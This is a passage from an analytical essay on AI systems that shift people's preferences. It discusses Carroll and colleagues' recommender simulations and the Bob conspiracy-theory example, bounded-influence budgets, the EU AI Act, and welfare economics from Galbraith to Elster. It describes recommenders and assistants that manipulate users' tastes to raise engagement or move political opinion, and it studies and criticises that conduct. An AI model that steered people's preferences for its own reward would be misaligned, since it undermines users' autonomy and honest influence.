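The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by a wide margin. But its users would, on balance, have disliked the items they picked if their tastes had developed under random recommendations. The distance from natural tastes is 8.58 (7.49 minus −1.09), and the penalty reduces it to 0.71. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, which would matter to a company that depends on engagement.

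The penalised long-horizon recommender also has a distance of −0.93 from initial tastes, which means the items it led people to pick suited their initial tastes better than their tastes at the time. "Distance" is a loose word for a quantity that can be negative, and a negative value isn't obviously good. It could mean that the system keeps catering to tastes people have outgrown.

In real life nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices. It ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the worst one, estimating that the unpenalised long-horizon recommender scored 2.05 by natural tastes when the true figure was −1.09. A regulator who relied on the model would have learned which recommender was worst, but not that its users, with their natural tastes, would have disliked what they were picking.

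The experiment shows that a developer can train a system to stay near a chosen baseline. It can't show that the baseline is the right one, because the penalty is based on an assumption that initial and natural tastes are safe. The results also depend on an invented psychology, in which users drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real people's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, and that they designed the simulation to reward manipulation.

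Even in this simulation the random feed wasn't neutral. Users who received random items drifted slowly towards the region opposite the one the unpenalised recommenders pushed them to. A random feed shows people whatever the stock contains, so if a car-makers' association uploaded half the videos about road pricing, about half the videos on that topic in a random feed would be the association's.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

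Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. They begin with a standard model of decision-making, in which a system in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The reward function is usually fixed, but in their version it depends on the person's "cognitive state", written $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how she judges the system's actions, including her beliefs, moods and preferences. The system's actions can change $\theta$.

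They can then define influence exactly by assuming that the system has an option to do nothing. If the system always does nothing, the person's cognitive state still changes over time. Its natural evolution is the set of probabilities of the paths it might take in that case. A system influences the person if its policy changes these probabilities. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person.

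Their main example concerns a man called Bob. At each step, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Conspiracy theories turn him into a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary state. Bob's two selves score the system's actions like this:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Believer Bob | −100 | 100 |

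Suppose the system adds up the scores that Bob gives at each step, as a recommender that maximises engagement roughly does. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20. Showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 from ordinary Bob and then 100 from Bob once he believes them, for a total of 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 and converting him earns 100. So over any period longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert Bob, although ordinary Bob hates the idea.

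The 2024 paper argues that even if the numbers are right, concluding that Bob is better off as a believer assumes we can add up the scores of two different selves on one scale. If ordinary Bob felt cheated by the sum, he could strengthen his objection to −1,000. By my arithmetic that would only delay his conversion, which would raise the total score from thirteen steps onwards. And if he could strengthen his objection further to block the conversion, the believer could raise his own score in response, and so on without end.

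Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose preferences they use to score each step:

| Objective | Who scores each step | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | Convert him | Pays the system to make him easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob as he ends up | Convert him | Ignores all his earlier selves |
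| Initial reward | Bob as he began | Leave him alone, or keep him a believer if he began as one | Locks in his starting point |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been under inaction | Leave him alone | Never improves on the natural path, and can still push people off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is, if he stays on the natural path | Leave him alone | Often permits little except inaction |
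| Myopic reward | Bob as he is, one step at a time | Leave him alone, or keep him a believer if he is one | Can still change people, and makes systems less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of Bob that somebody has chosen | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob, against inaction | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |

The natural shifts reward, the closest relative of the 2022 paper's second baseline, scores a system's actions by the preferences people would have had under inaction. Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that this doesn't prevent the system from influencing their actual preferences. Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, but he would hate being one. Left alone, he would keep his ambition and never act on it. The system will therefore urge him to write, and will keep him writing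 after he has become miserable.

The constrained version does leave them alone, since it only allows policies that keep the person on the natural path. But under that constraint, a system can't help anyone change for the better.

The 2024 paper proposes ParetoUD, which tries to allow for this. A policy passes its test only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as inaction. The system then picks a policy that passes and that no other passing policy beats. This would permit a good deal of uncontroversial help. But a policy fails if even one version of the person prefers inaction, and inaction itself always passes, so in Bob's case it is the only policy left.

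### The same numbers for a personal trainer

Carroll and colleagues then give a second example that is mathematically identical to Bob's case. Diana is lying on her couch, tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she values being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic, values nudges at 100, and is glad that the trainer nudged her.

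Most readers will find Diana's trainer much less sinister than Bob's recommender, although some may think the trainer should leave her alone. If we think the trainer should nudge Diana but the recommender should not nudge Bob, no rule based only on mathematical structure can get both cases right, because the two cases have the same structure.

The point also applies to schools. Suppose a boy finds reading tedious, but his teacher makes him do it until he reads for pleasure and is grateful to her. We could give his two selves the same scores as Bob's. The teacher has influenced the boy in the exact sense of the 2024 definition, since his preferences would have developed differently if she had done nothing. The system that turned Bob into a believer has influenced Bob in the same sense.

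One objection is that the model leaves out relevant facts, for example that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept in their 2024 paper that their argument relies partly on such omissions. One could add a variable for whether the system lied, or whether the person had agreed to be pushed. But then that variable, rather than the comparison with inaction, would distinguish the teacher from the recommender. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that anyone could record every morally relevant detail for a system as open-ended as a social media feed.

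Inaction is hard to define for many systems. A feed, for example, has to show something. In an example about clickbait, the 2024 paper treats ordinary news as the do-nothing option because a site that ranks posts by users' votes would probably show it by default, but describes this choice as somewhat arbitrary. Studies of how much feeds amplify certain content have used a chronological feed, a rival recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all as the baseline. Each would give a different natural path and so a different amount of influence.

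### A budget for influence

If all systems influence people, perhaps the sensible rule is to limit how much. Kanwal and Tran propose a constraint of this kind, which they call bounded influence. Let $\theta_t$ be a person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ the system's policy and $\pi_0$ a baseline policy. The gap at time $t$ is the distance between her expected preferences under the two policies:

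$$\Delta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

The system must keep the gap below a ceiling $\delta_{\max}$ at every moment and keep the sum of the gaps over the period below a budget $B$.

Unlike the random recommender, this baseline depends on the context. Sometimes it may be minimal intervention, but for an educational system it might be a human tutor. This handles the case of the reading teacher, because if an AI tutor made a boy love books as much as a good human tutor would, the gap would be about zero. But somebody has to decide which situations count as education and which tutor to use. A company could call its road-pricing assistant a civic education service and compare it with an enthusiastic geography teacher to make the gap look small.

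Kanwal and Tran only sketch the constraint, leaving the distance measure, the limits and the baseline open. If the ceiling in the invented country is four points, the company complies when the baseline is no assistant (a gap of three points) but breaks the rule when the baseline is the equal-space assistant (a gap of five).

The budget gives odder results, because it keeps counting a gap that has stopped growing. Suppose the three-point gap opened evenly over 24 months. The monthly gaps would add up to 37.5. If the gap then stayed at three points, it would add another three every month and exceed a budget of 50 in the fifth month, although the assistant had no further effect. Lasting influence therefore uses more of the budget than passing influence, so a good lesson that people remember could use more of it than an advertisement they forget.

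Kanwal and Tran intend the ceiling to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits only the size of the gap. A system could open the largest permitted gap in a single day and then hold it there. Limiting speed would require a cap on how much the gap may grow from one step to the next.

All these models describe one person. Carroll and colleagues suggest that theirs could be extended to a whole society by replacing one person's changing preferences with the combined preferences of a group. It would then apply to collective manipulation, but combining preferences can hide influence. If an assistant made a million people more favourable to road pricing and a different million less favourable, average support might stay at 43%, and comparing averages would not reveal the influence. A critic would need to compare the whole spread of opinion, or follow individuals.

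### What would a balanced assistant be?

When most people already use an assistant, its absence may not be a realistic alternative. A critic might more usefully ask what people would have wanted if the assistant had been politically balanced. The 41% group in the invented country represents this case. But "balanced" has at least three meanings here, which would produce different assistants.

An assistant could give each side equal space, but it would first need a list of sides. For road pricing, the obvious ones are support and opposition, though some people want to ban cars from city centres altogether and others want free buses. If the assistant gives all four positions equal space, three of them may be against road pricing.

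The assistant could instead reflect public opinion, giving opponents 60% of the space when 60% of the public are opposed. This keeps fringe views in proportion, but the assistant may itself be changing public opinion. When support reaches 46%, the assistant would give supporters more space, partly because of its own earlier influence. Fixing the proportions at their level two years ago would avoid this feedback loop, but it would treat the past as the standard.

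An assistant could also follow the experts. If nine out of ten of the country's transport economists thought that road pricing reduces congestion, an assistant that gave both answers equal time would mislead people about the state of knowledge. But economists are no better placed than a nurse who has to drive to a night shift to judge whether charging her is fair. An assistant could follow the experts on facts and give equal space to different values, although people often disagree about which questions are factual and which are about values.

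AI developers have published tests of balance. In October 2025 OpenAI described one that grades ChatGPT's answers to several hundred political questions, worded from different political standpoints, for faults such as offering its own opinions or covering only one side. In November 2025 Anthropic described one that gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing sides and grades whether the two answers are equally helpful. These tests mostly check for equal treatment and don't measure how the answers affect the people who read them.

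An assistant that treats both sides equally can still have unequal effects. Suppose it writes equally good arguments for and against road pricing on request, and so passes the paired test. If four-fifths of the requests come from supporters drafting letters to newspapers, it will still supply the country's letters pages with many more arguments for road pricing than against. The equal-space assistant in the example also has an effect, since its users are two points less favourable than people with no assistant, perhaps because they heard good objections for the first time. A balanced assistant can therefore serve as a baseline, but one has to argue that its own influence is the right one.

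### A decision they would not otherwise have taken

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act also uses a counterfactual baseline. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if, among other conditions, the techniques cause people to take a decision that they "would not have otherwise taken". The article covers groups as well as individuals.

The comparison is only one of the conditions. The system must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The impairment condition protects the reading teacher and the honest assistant, who may change people's decisions without impairing their judgement. The drafters therefore needed the counterfactual only to establish that the technique made a difference, not to separate good influence from bad.

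The article doesn't spell out what "otherwise" includes. Since the technique has to cause the decision, the natural comparison is with the same system without the technique, rather than with no system. If the company in the example had programmed its assistant to invent statistics, a court would want to know how its users would have decided after talking to an otherwise identical assistant that told the truth. None of the four figures measures this. The three-point gap between users and non-users includes the effects of the assistant's true statements, tone and convenience.

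The article also concerns decisions, whereas the pollsters recorded opinions. A referendum would turn opinions into decisions, but because the ballot is secret, it would be hard to show whose decision had changed. The pollsters' figures could at best show that some number of people would have voted differently.

### Four ways the comparison fails

The 43% group has been influenced too. If a newspaper whose owner sells cars has misled people in the group about road pricing, an assistant that corrected the newspaper's errors would show up as a large influence in the comparison. A critic can fairly reply that she only claimed the group was free of this company's influence. But then she can only say what the company changed, not that the change was wrong.

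Preferences can also change for the worse without the system. If a rumour that the cameras cause cancer would have cut support for road pricing to 20%, an assistant that kept it at 40% by debunking the rumour would have a gap of 20 points from the natural path. The natural shifts reward would be based on the preferences people would have had under the rumour's influence. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient where existing preferences encode harm, such as in discrimination, addiction and violence, and say that protecting people's agency may then require intervention. But a rule that allows intervention whenever the natural path is harmful needs a view about what is harmful, and avoiding such views was much of the appeal of asking what people would otherwise have wanted.

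A strict rule against departing from the natural path would also forbid helpful teaching. A person who learns from an assistant that the charge would pay for a bus to her village may come to support road pricing, and that is a departure. One can permit it by loosening the rule, for instance with a budget, but the budget would permit an equally large change that came from a lie. One can also require that people approve of the change, before it or afterwards. Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD does roughly this, by asking every version of the person, and it lets the pupil's bored younger self veto his education. (Whether approval after reflection can do better is a question about how people came to want something, which a later section discusses.)

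The last problem is finding evidence of what people would have wanted without the system. Researchers need a comparison group that doesn't have it, and that group shrinks as the system spreads. Globo and Fox News spread slowly enough that such groups existed for years, but a new AI assistant can reach a whole country in months. After that, most people who don't use it will be those who refuse to or can't, and their views on road pricing probably differ from users' views for other reasons.

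Even before then, the assistant may have influenced the comparison group. Suppose that support would have reached only 42% if the assistant had never existed. Non-users pick up some of its arguments from colleagues who consult it daily, so their support rises to 43%. Pollsters then find a gap of three points between users and non-users, although the assistant's full effect on users is four. The more its users talk to other people, the smaller the measured gap becomes. If those conversations changed views across the entire country, the polls could show no effect at all.

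A company could reduce this problem by launching its assistant in randomly chosen towns first and surveying the others before they got it. Comparing whole towns would capture much of what people pass on to their neighbours, though not what spreads through national newspapers or a parliament whose members all use the assistant. The company would have to do this before everybody has the assistant, since switching it off later may not undo its effects, as with X's feed algorithm. After that, it could still compare two versions of the assistant, but this would show only the difference between them.

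The remaining option is to estimate the missing group with a model, as Carroll and colleagues did in 2022. Their model predicted how simulated users would respond to a random recommender, although it had no data from one running alone. They could check the prediction because they had programmed the users' psychology themselves. In a real country, the data would come from people already influenced by earlier feeds and assistants, and if everyone has the assistant, there is no one left to check the model's 43% against.

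## Advertising and the welfare economics of changing tastes

A critic who can't find out what people would otherwise have wanted can still argue that whoever created a want deserves no credit for satisfying it. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made this argument about American industry in *The Dependence Effect* (1958), which started a debate about whether economists can judge anything by people's preferences once those preferences change.

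### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

Economists defended ever-rising output by pointing to people's unsatisfied wants. Galbraith answered that wants can't justify the production that creates them. Production creates wants passively, when people see what their neighbours have bought, and actively, through advertising, on which American firms spent about $110 billion in 1987. He imagined a man whom demons attack every morning with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. If the demons come uninvited, we should help him find the shirts. But if he bred the demons himself, and trying to satisfy them only stirs them up, he might be better off with fewer demons.

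Galbraith concluded that we can't assume people are better off at a higher level of production than at a lower one. Suppose a family wants 50 things and owns 40, and after years of growth and advertising it wants 100 and owns 90. It lacks 10 things in both cases, so if well-being depended only on that gap, the extra 50 things would not have made the family better off.

Friedrich Hayek, an economist who defended free markets, replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He agreed that, apart from food, shelter and sex, we learn almost all our wants from other people, but denied that this makes them unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. Schools deliberately teach children to like poetry, and this doesn't make a pupil's love of it worthless.

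Galbraith makes two claims. The first is that a firm can't cite a want it created as proof that its product is worth making, which also applied to the headteacher and her pupils' Latin. Hayek's example of novels doesn't refute this claim, because a defender of novels can point instead to what readers get out of them. Galbraith's second claim is that a want can't be urgent if advertising can create it, since a hungry man needs nobody to tell him about food. Hayek is right to reject this. A diabetic wants insulin only because other people discovered it and told her about it, yet she needs it urgently. So a critic who shows that the assistant in the invented country created some of the support for road pricing has removed one argument for the policy but hasn't given an argument against it.

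Hayek also argued that no producer can "determine" what consumers want, because competitors, neighbours and much else influence them too. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could. His point about novels would hold even in a country with one publisher, but his point about producers seems to need many competing influences, though Hayek thought it didn't. He wrote that even if each consumer faced pressure from only one producer, the more powerful example of other consumers would soon offset the harm.

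That is plausible if different producers influence different consumers, or if people learn from their neighbours' bad purchases. It is much less plausible if one producer reaches nearly everybody, because the neighbours then pass on the same influence. In the invented country, even people who don't use the assistant hear its arguments from colleagues who do. Hayek's threshold is also high. An assistant that moves support by three points has not determined what the country wants, but that shift can decide a close referendum.

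### Why economists hold tastes fixed

Welfare economics judges policies by how well off they leave people. Cost-benefit analysis does this in money, by adding up what the winners would pay for a policy and subtracting what the losers would need as compensation. This requires each person to rank outcomes the same way before and after the policy. If the policy changes someone's ranking, the old and new rankings may lead to different judgments of the policy.

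Suppose a driver's tastes depend on the system she is used to. The table shows what each system is worth to her in pounds a year.

| Her tastes, formed by living with | Free roads | Road pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Free roads | £100 | £60 |
| Road pricing | £60 | £100 |

Road pricing leaves her £40 a year worse off by her old tastes and £40 better off by the tastes she acquires once it is in place. Each set of tastes favours the system she has when she holds it, so no ranking of the two systems holds for both sets. Adding the two figures would give a tie, but it would also assume that the scores of two different selves can be measured on one scale, which was the difficulty with Bob and his conspiracy theories.

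Now reverse the tastes, so that she always prefers the system she doesn't have.

| Her tastes, formed by living with | Free roads | Road pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Free roads | £60 | £100 |
| Road pricing | £100 | £60 |

She votes for road pricing when the roads are free and votes to abolish it once it is in place. Each change makes her £40 better off by the tastes she has when she votes, yet after two changes she is back where she began. If each change also cost her £10 in tax, she would still vote for it. After two changes she would have the same roads and £20 less, and she would vote for pricing again.

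### When improvements cannot go round in a circle

The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker worked out the conditions that rule out such circles. In *The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy* (2017), he considers what he calls an improvement sequence, a series of changes in which a person prefers each new situation to the last, judging by the tastes she formed in the last one. His example of a sequence that goes wrong is the Grimms' tale of Hans in Luck, who starts with a lump of gold and makes one happy exchange after another until he has nothing. If Hans would then accept a lump of gold, the sequence is a circle.

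Von Weizsäcker's condition concerns what happens to a person's tastes after she moves. Write $\rho(x)$ for the tastes that living with $x$ gives her. Her tastes are status-quo-favouring if, for any two options,

$$y \succ_{\rho(x)} x \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; y \succ_{\rho(y)} x$$

In words, if she prefers $y$ to $x$ while she is used to $x$, she still prefers $y$ once she is used to it. So she never regrets a move she wanted to make. The driver in the first table meets this condition, but the driver in the second does not. Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences "adaptive". The philosopher Jon Elster uses the word more narrowly, for wants that shrink to fit what people can get.

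He proves that if tastes are status-quo-favouring, no improvement sequence goes round in a circle, and that if no sequence does, tastes must be status-quo-favouring. The converse is easy to see: someone who regrets a move will want to move back, and that closes the circle. The other direction is harder, and the condition isn't enough by itself. A third option is enough to break it:

| Her tastes, formed by living with | Free roads | City-centre charge | Charge per mile |
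|---|---|---|---|
| Free roads | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| City-centre charge | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Charge per mile | 3 | 1 | 2 |

This driver moves from free roads to a city-centre charge, then to a charge per mile, then back to free roads. After each step she is glad she took it, so her tastes favour the status quo, but she still ends up where she started.

Von Weizsäcker's proof excludes such cases by assuming that the options are baskets of goods whose quantities can vary smoothly, that more of everything is always better, and that tastes differ from one another in a regular way. With two goods, the last assumption means that if two tastes produce different indifference curves (curves joining baskets a person likes equally) through the same basket, those curves never cross again. These assumptions suit shopping better than a choice among three traffic laws, although von Weizsäcker is convinced that the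 theory extends beyond shopping.

He also thinks people's tastes do favour the status quo, because habits are strong, switching is costly and people know most about what they already have. This is often true, but people also get bored with what they have, and the fashion industry depends on that boredom.

### Choosing the order of the steps

Even where no circles are possible, the order of the steps can decide where someone ends up. Suppose the driver's scores are these:

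| Her tastes, formed by living with | Free roads | City-centre charge | Charge per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free roads | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| City-centre charge | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Charge per mile | 3 | 6 | 9 |

A minister who wants a charge per mile will lose by 2 to 5 if he proposes it outright. If he proposes the city-centre charge first, he wins by 6 to 5. Once drivers are used to it, he can propose the charge per mile and win by 8 to 7. The driver never regrets a step and never goes in a circle, but she ends up with the option she originally ranked last. Von Weizsäcker accepts that this can happen. He says the final situation is then "indirectly" preferred to the first, but that might not reassure the driver with her original tastes.

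Whoever controls the order of changes may also be able to choose the outcome. For example, drivers used to free roads might welcome either road pricing or a tax-funded bus network, slightly prefer pricing, and yet come to prefer whichever they live with. Bus companies could then secure the bus network by proposing it first. An assistant that decides which reform to mention first would have the same power, and all its users might be sincerely pleased with the result.

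Von Weizsäcker sees a good side to this power. Because most people favour what they already have, majority votes would reject many changes that people would later be glad of. He therefore welcomes what he calls the preference entrepreneur, who launches a product before there is enough demand to cover its costs and relies on its presence to change people's tastes. His example is Steve Jobs. Galbraith would say that such a firm fills a void it created. Both descriptions fit the same sequence of events, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

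Von Weizsäcker's case for the legitimacy of influence rests on more than the theorem. He sorts influences by whether the influencer intends them and whether they dominate or compete with others. Parents intend to shape their children and at first dominate them, while advertisers in a competitive market intend to shape customers but have rivals. He places manipulation close to influence that is both intended and dominant. He holds that people's preferences can usually measure their welfare as long as nobody has a monopoly of influence over them. When people imitate someone who has no rivals and an interest in manipulating them, he thinks the state may have reason to intervene even if no circle results. He therefore openly relies on competition, which Hayek claimed not to need.

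### Is information or competition enough?

Viktor Vanberg, who belongs to the same German tradition of studying the legal rules that markets need, tries to avoid ranking outcomes across different tastes. He would respect whatever people choose now, provided they choose voluntarily and with good information. In his view, economists may advise people but not overrule them.

An experiment that Scott Halpern and colleagues published in 2013 suggests that information is a weak safeguard. Terminally ill patients filled in forms choosing between comfort care and treatment to extend their lives. When comfort care was ticked in advance, 77% chose it, compared with 66% when neither option was ticked and 43% when life extension was ticked. The researchers then told the patients that the ticks had been assigned at random and offered them the chance to change their minds. Only two of 132 did.

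The patients may have had no firm view beforehand and adopted whichever one the form suggested. If so, there was no earlier preference for the information to restore. Or they may have been tired of a painful subject. Either way, all three forms would pass a test based only on whether people were informed and free to choose, although the forms led to very different care.

Competition has a similar weakness. A person who faces twenty rival sources of advice may feel overwhelmed and take the default, so more competition can leave her with less control over what she comes to want. Amartya Sen's distinction between the opportunities people have and the process by which they choose helps explain this. Von Weizsäcker's test covers the range of influences around a person but not her ability to question them.

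### Keeping tastes fixed, or judging the people formed

George Stigler and Gary Becker took the opposite approach in their 1977 article *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They proposed that economists treat tastes as stable and much the same for everyone, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes, knowledge and skills. On their account, someone who listens to a lot of music gets better at appreciating it and so enjoys each hour more, but her desire for musical enjoyment has not changed. Likewise, a driver who comes round to road pricing may always have wanted quick journeys and only now learned that charges bring them about.

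This restores a single ranking, and it fits cases of learning well. But one can redescribe almost any change in this way. For example, one could say that Bob, after a month of conspiracy theories, has become skilled at enjoying them. Anyone who thinks something went wrong with Bob must say which knowledge is false and which skills are not worth having, and assuming fixed tastes does not help them decide.

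Herbert Gintis argued in the 1970s that if institutions shape people, economists should judge institutions partly by the people they form. A workplace might give its workers everything they want and still be a bad one if it has stunted their abilities. Gintis's frequent collaborator Samuel Bowles reviewed the evidence for the premise in his 1998 article *Endogenous Preferences*. He discussed the sociologist Melvin Kohn's finding that people who direct their own work tend to value self-direction more generally, including in their children. This kind of evidence is hard to interpret, since independent-minded people may seek out independent work. It supports the claim that economic institutions shape values, but doesn't establish which values economists should use to judge those institutions.

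Gintis's standard doesn't count satisfied wants, so it avoids rewarding a system for wants it has created. But it needs an account of what a well-formed person is like. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to induce, as Galbraith complained of producers. Ruan would measure a system's value by how much it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. Like Gintis's standard, this measure needs an account of how people should develop, here a theory of flourishing. It also needs a counterfactual baseline, and a critic may dispute both.

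Measuring happiness instead of preferences would not avoid the difficulty. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) points out that institutions also shape the aspirations against which people judge their lives. If an advertising campaign raises everyone's idea of a decent kitchen, people may report lower satisfaction with kitchens that haven't changed.

### Policies that change the people they affect

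Officials deciding on a road or a tax can't wait for agreement on these questions. They have to choose whether to value the policy by people's current preferences or by the preferences people will have after living with it.

Von Weizsäcker thinks that cost-benefit analysis, as economists practise it, still works when preferences change, provided they favour the status quo, though a bias towards the status quo remains. With such preferences, a person who approves of a change beforehand will also approve of it afterwards, but she may reject changes that she would have been glad of. In the first table in this discussion, for example, an analyst who uses the driver's old tastes will reject road pricing because it costs her £40, although she would later have valued it £40 above free roads.

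But it protects her only from regret. Von Weizsäcker's example of good regulation is door-to-door selling, where lawmakers who noticed that many customers regretted their purchases might give them a right to return the goods. This works because the customers' tastes recover after the salesman leaves. If his influence lasted, nobody would complain, and a regulator who waited for complaints would miss the sellers who had changed their customers' tastes most.

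Climate policy raises the problem on a larger scale because it lasts for decades. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) point to influences on people's transport preferences that persist after they move house. They argue that policies which change preferences can change the cost of cutting carbon emissions, and so the best level for a carbon tax. If new cycle lanes make people enjoy cycling, for example, a lower tax might achieve the same cut. But an economist who counts this as a saving has to decide whether the new enjoyment is a benefit of the policy or merely a result of it.

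The economists Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz have argued that endogenous preferences undermine the case for cost-benefit analysis of climate policy. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) examines their argument and finds that promising solutions for small interventions, such as nudges, don't carry over to large ones. It offers a framework meant to keep preferences central to assessing large interventions too. AI raises the same problem of scale, because a widely used assistant leaves few unaffected people to compare its users with.

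*For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous*, a VoxEU article, reports that several precise methods for this kind of analysis now exist but reach differing conclusions. It favors a democratic answer, because special interests may shape preferences for their own benefit if society doesn't debate how preferences form and control the decisions that influence them. A vote at least makes the choice public. But voters would decide by their present preferences, which the assistant in the invented country has already had two years to influence.

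### The manipulation externality

An externality is an effect on other people that no price reflects, as when a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, extends the idea to preferences. He examines what further conditions the second theorem of welfare economics needs when some of the traders are very capable AI systems. The theorem states that, under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient distribution of goods by moving money between people and then letting them trade. A distribution is efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

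One requirement is that nobody tampers with people's preferences after the money is transferred but before they trade. Suppose a government gives households enough money that, with their present tastes, they will insulate their homes. Before they spend it, a company's shopping assistant persuades them to want jet skis instead. The plan then fails because its prices and payments were set for their old tastes.

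Perrier's definition starts from a person's preference-forming process, written $\Phi_i$, which turns her history of training, information and surroundings into a ranking of options. A manipulation externality occurs when another agent's action changes this process. The externality matters for the plan if it changes which affordable options she prefers to the one intended for her, and if nobody has anticipated it, priced it, compensated her for it or governed it through rights. A change is benign if it comes from her own "admissible learning" or from public information, or if she still prefers no affordable option to the one the plan gives her. Perrier limits the definition to changes that another agent strategically induces, so that it doesn't cover every change in preferences.

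The word "strategically" excludes some influences. A neighbour who never meant anyone to copy his garden is not manipulating the street. But a reading teacher acts strategically when she sets out to change what a boy enjoys, and so does anyone who campaigns honestly for road pricing. A bias that an AI assistant acquired by accident in training may not count as strategic. The word covers any influence that somebody planned, whether good or bad.

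The exceptions therefore have to separate teaching from manipulation, but the definition doesn't supply standards for deciding which learning is admissible. Information can be public and false, like the statistics of a dishonest state broadcaster. The definition also takes as its baseline the preference-forming process in place when the government announces its plan. That baseline includes whatever the broadcaster has already done to the process, so a newcomer who undoes it in private conversations may be the one who imposes the externality under this definition.

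Compensation again raises the question of whether to use the old tastes or the new ones. A factory that dirties its neighbours' washing can compensate them because they know what clean washing is worth to them. If a company changes what someone wants and then offers her £50 in compensation, she might have refused it with her old tastes but think it generous with her new ones.

So even with the word "strategically" in the definition, the baseline problem remains in how "admissible" and "public" are interpreted and in the choice of starting date. Perrier's definition still identifies the influences that would upset a plan for distributing goods, as the theorem requires, but that is different from identifying the influences that wrong people. If an AI system persuaded poor households to want nothing beyond the little that the plan allotted them, the plan would work perfectly, and the change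 would count as benign under the definition.

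## Adaptive preferences and the options people had

Poor households can come to want only the little they have, even if no AI system persuades them to. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster illustrates this with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster writes that, on a theory that counts only satisfied wants, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps him away from the grapes, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his preferences are a poor justification for keeping him away.

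Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences, using the term more narrowly than von Weizsäcker does. They suggest another baseline for claims of mass influence, in which a critic can ask what people would want if they had more options, rather than if they had heard fewer messages.

### Adaptation and character planning

Elster had explained the mechanism a year earlier in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982). Wanting things one can't have is unpleasant, and sometimes the mind relieves the tension by dropping the want. The person doesn't decide to do this. It happens "behind my back", as Elster puts it. He contrasts it with character planning, in which someone understands why she is frustrated and deliberately tries to change her wants, as Stoic and Buddhist teachers recommend. She is acting on a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have.

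Adaptation and character planning often have different results too. Adaptation tends to overshoot, so people want less than they could get. It also usually lowers their opinion of what is out of reach, whereas character planning raises their opinion of what is within reach. In Elster's example, a man in a mediocre marriage can dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him or cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him.

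Adaptation also differs from learning. Suppose a farm labourer moves to the city reluctantly and then comes to prefer it. She may have learned what cities are like, or she may have resigned herself to where she now lives. Elster's test is what happens if she moves back. If she has learned something, she will normally keep her new opinion of the city, but if she has only resigned herself, she will come to prefer the countryside again. The test is imperfect, because some addictions are also irreversible, but researchers can observe the result.

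The fox is an awkward example of adaptive preference. In the French version of the fable, he wrongly says that the grapes are too green, and Elster classes such mistakes as wishful thinking. A fox with a purely adaptive preference would know that the grapes were ripe but no longer care for ripe grapes.

### A rule against reversals

We can seldom observe how someone formed a preference, so Elster tentatively proposes a condition that looks only at how people rank things. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be two sets of feasible options, and let $P_1$ and $P_2$ mean "strictly prefers" when the person faces each set. There should then be no options $x$ and $y$, whether feasible or not, for which

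$$x\,P_1\,y \quad\text{and}\quad y\,P_2\,x$$

In words, a change in what someone can get should not reverse any of her strict preferences, though it may turn a strict preference into indifference or indifference into a strict preference.

Suppose the fox can reach every fruit in the garden, and prefers grapes to raspberries and raspberries to strawberries. Then the vine grows too tall for him.

| The fox's ranking once the grapes are out of reach | Strict preferences reversed | Elster's condition |
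|---|---|---|
| Grapes, then raspberries, then strawberries | None | Met |
| Grapes and raspberries equal, then strawberries | None | Met |
| Raspberries, then grapes, then strawberries | Grapes over raspberries | Broken |
| Strawberries, then raspberries, then grapes | All three | Broken |

In the second row, the fox has stopped longing for grapes, which is a reasonable response to losing them. In the third row, he thinks grapes are worse than raspberries, although only the height of the vine has changed. In the last row, he has also changed his mind about raspberries and strawberries, though losing the grapes gave him no reason to. The fox in the fable also breaks the condition if he once preferred eating the grapes to leaving them and now prefers leaving them.

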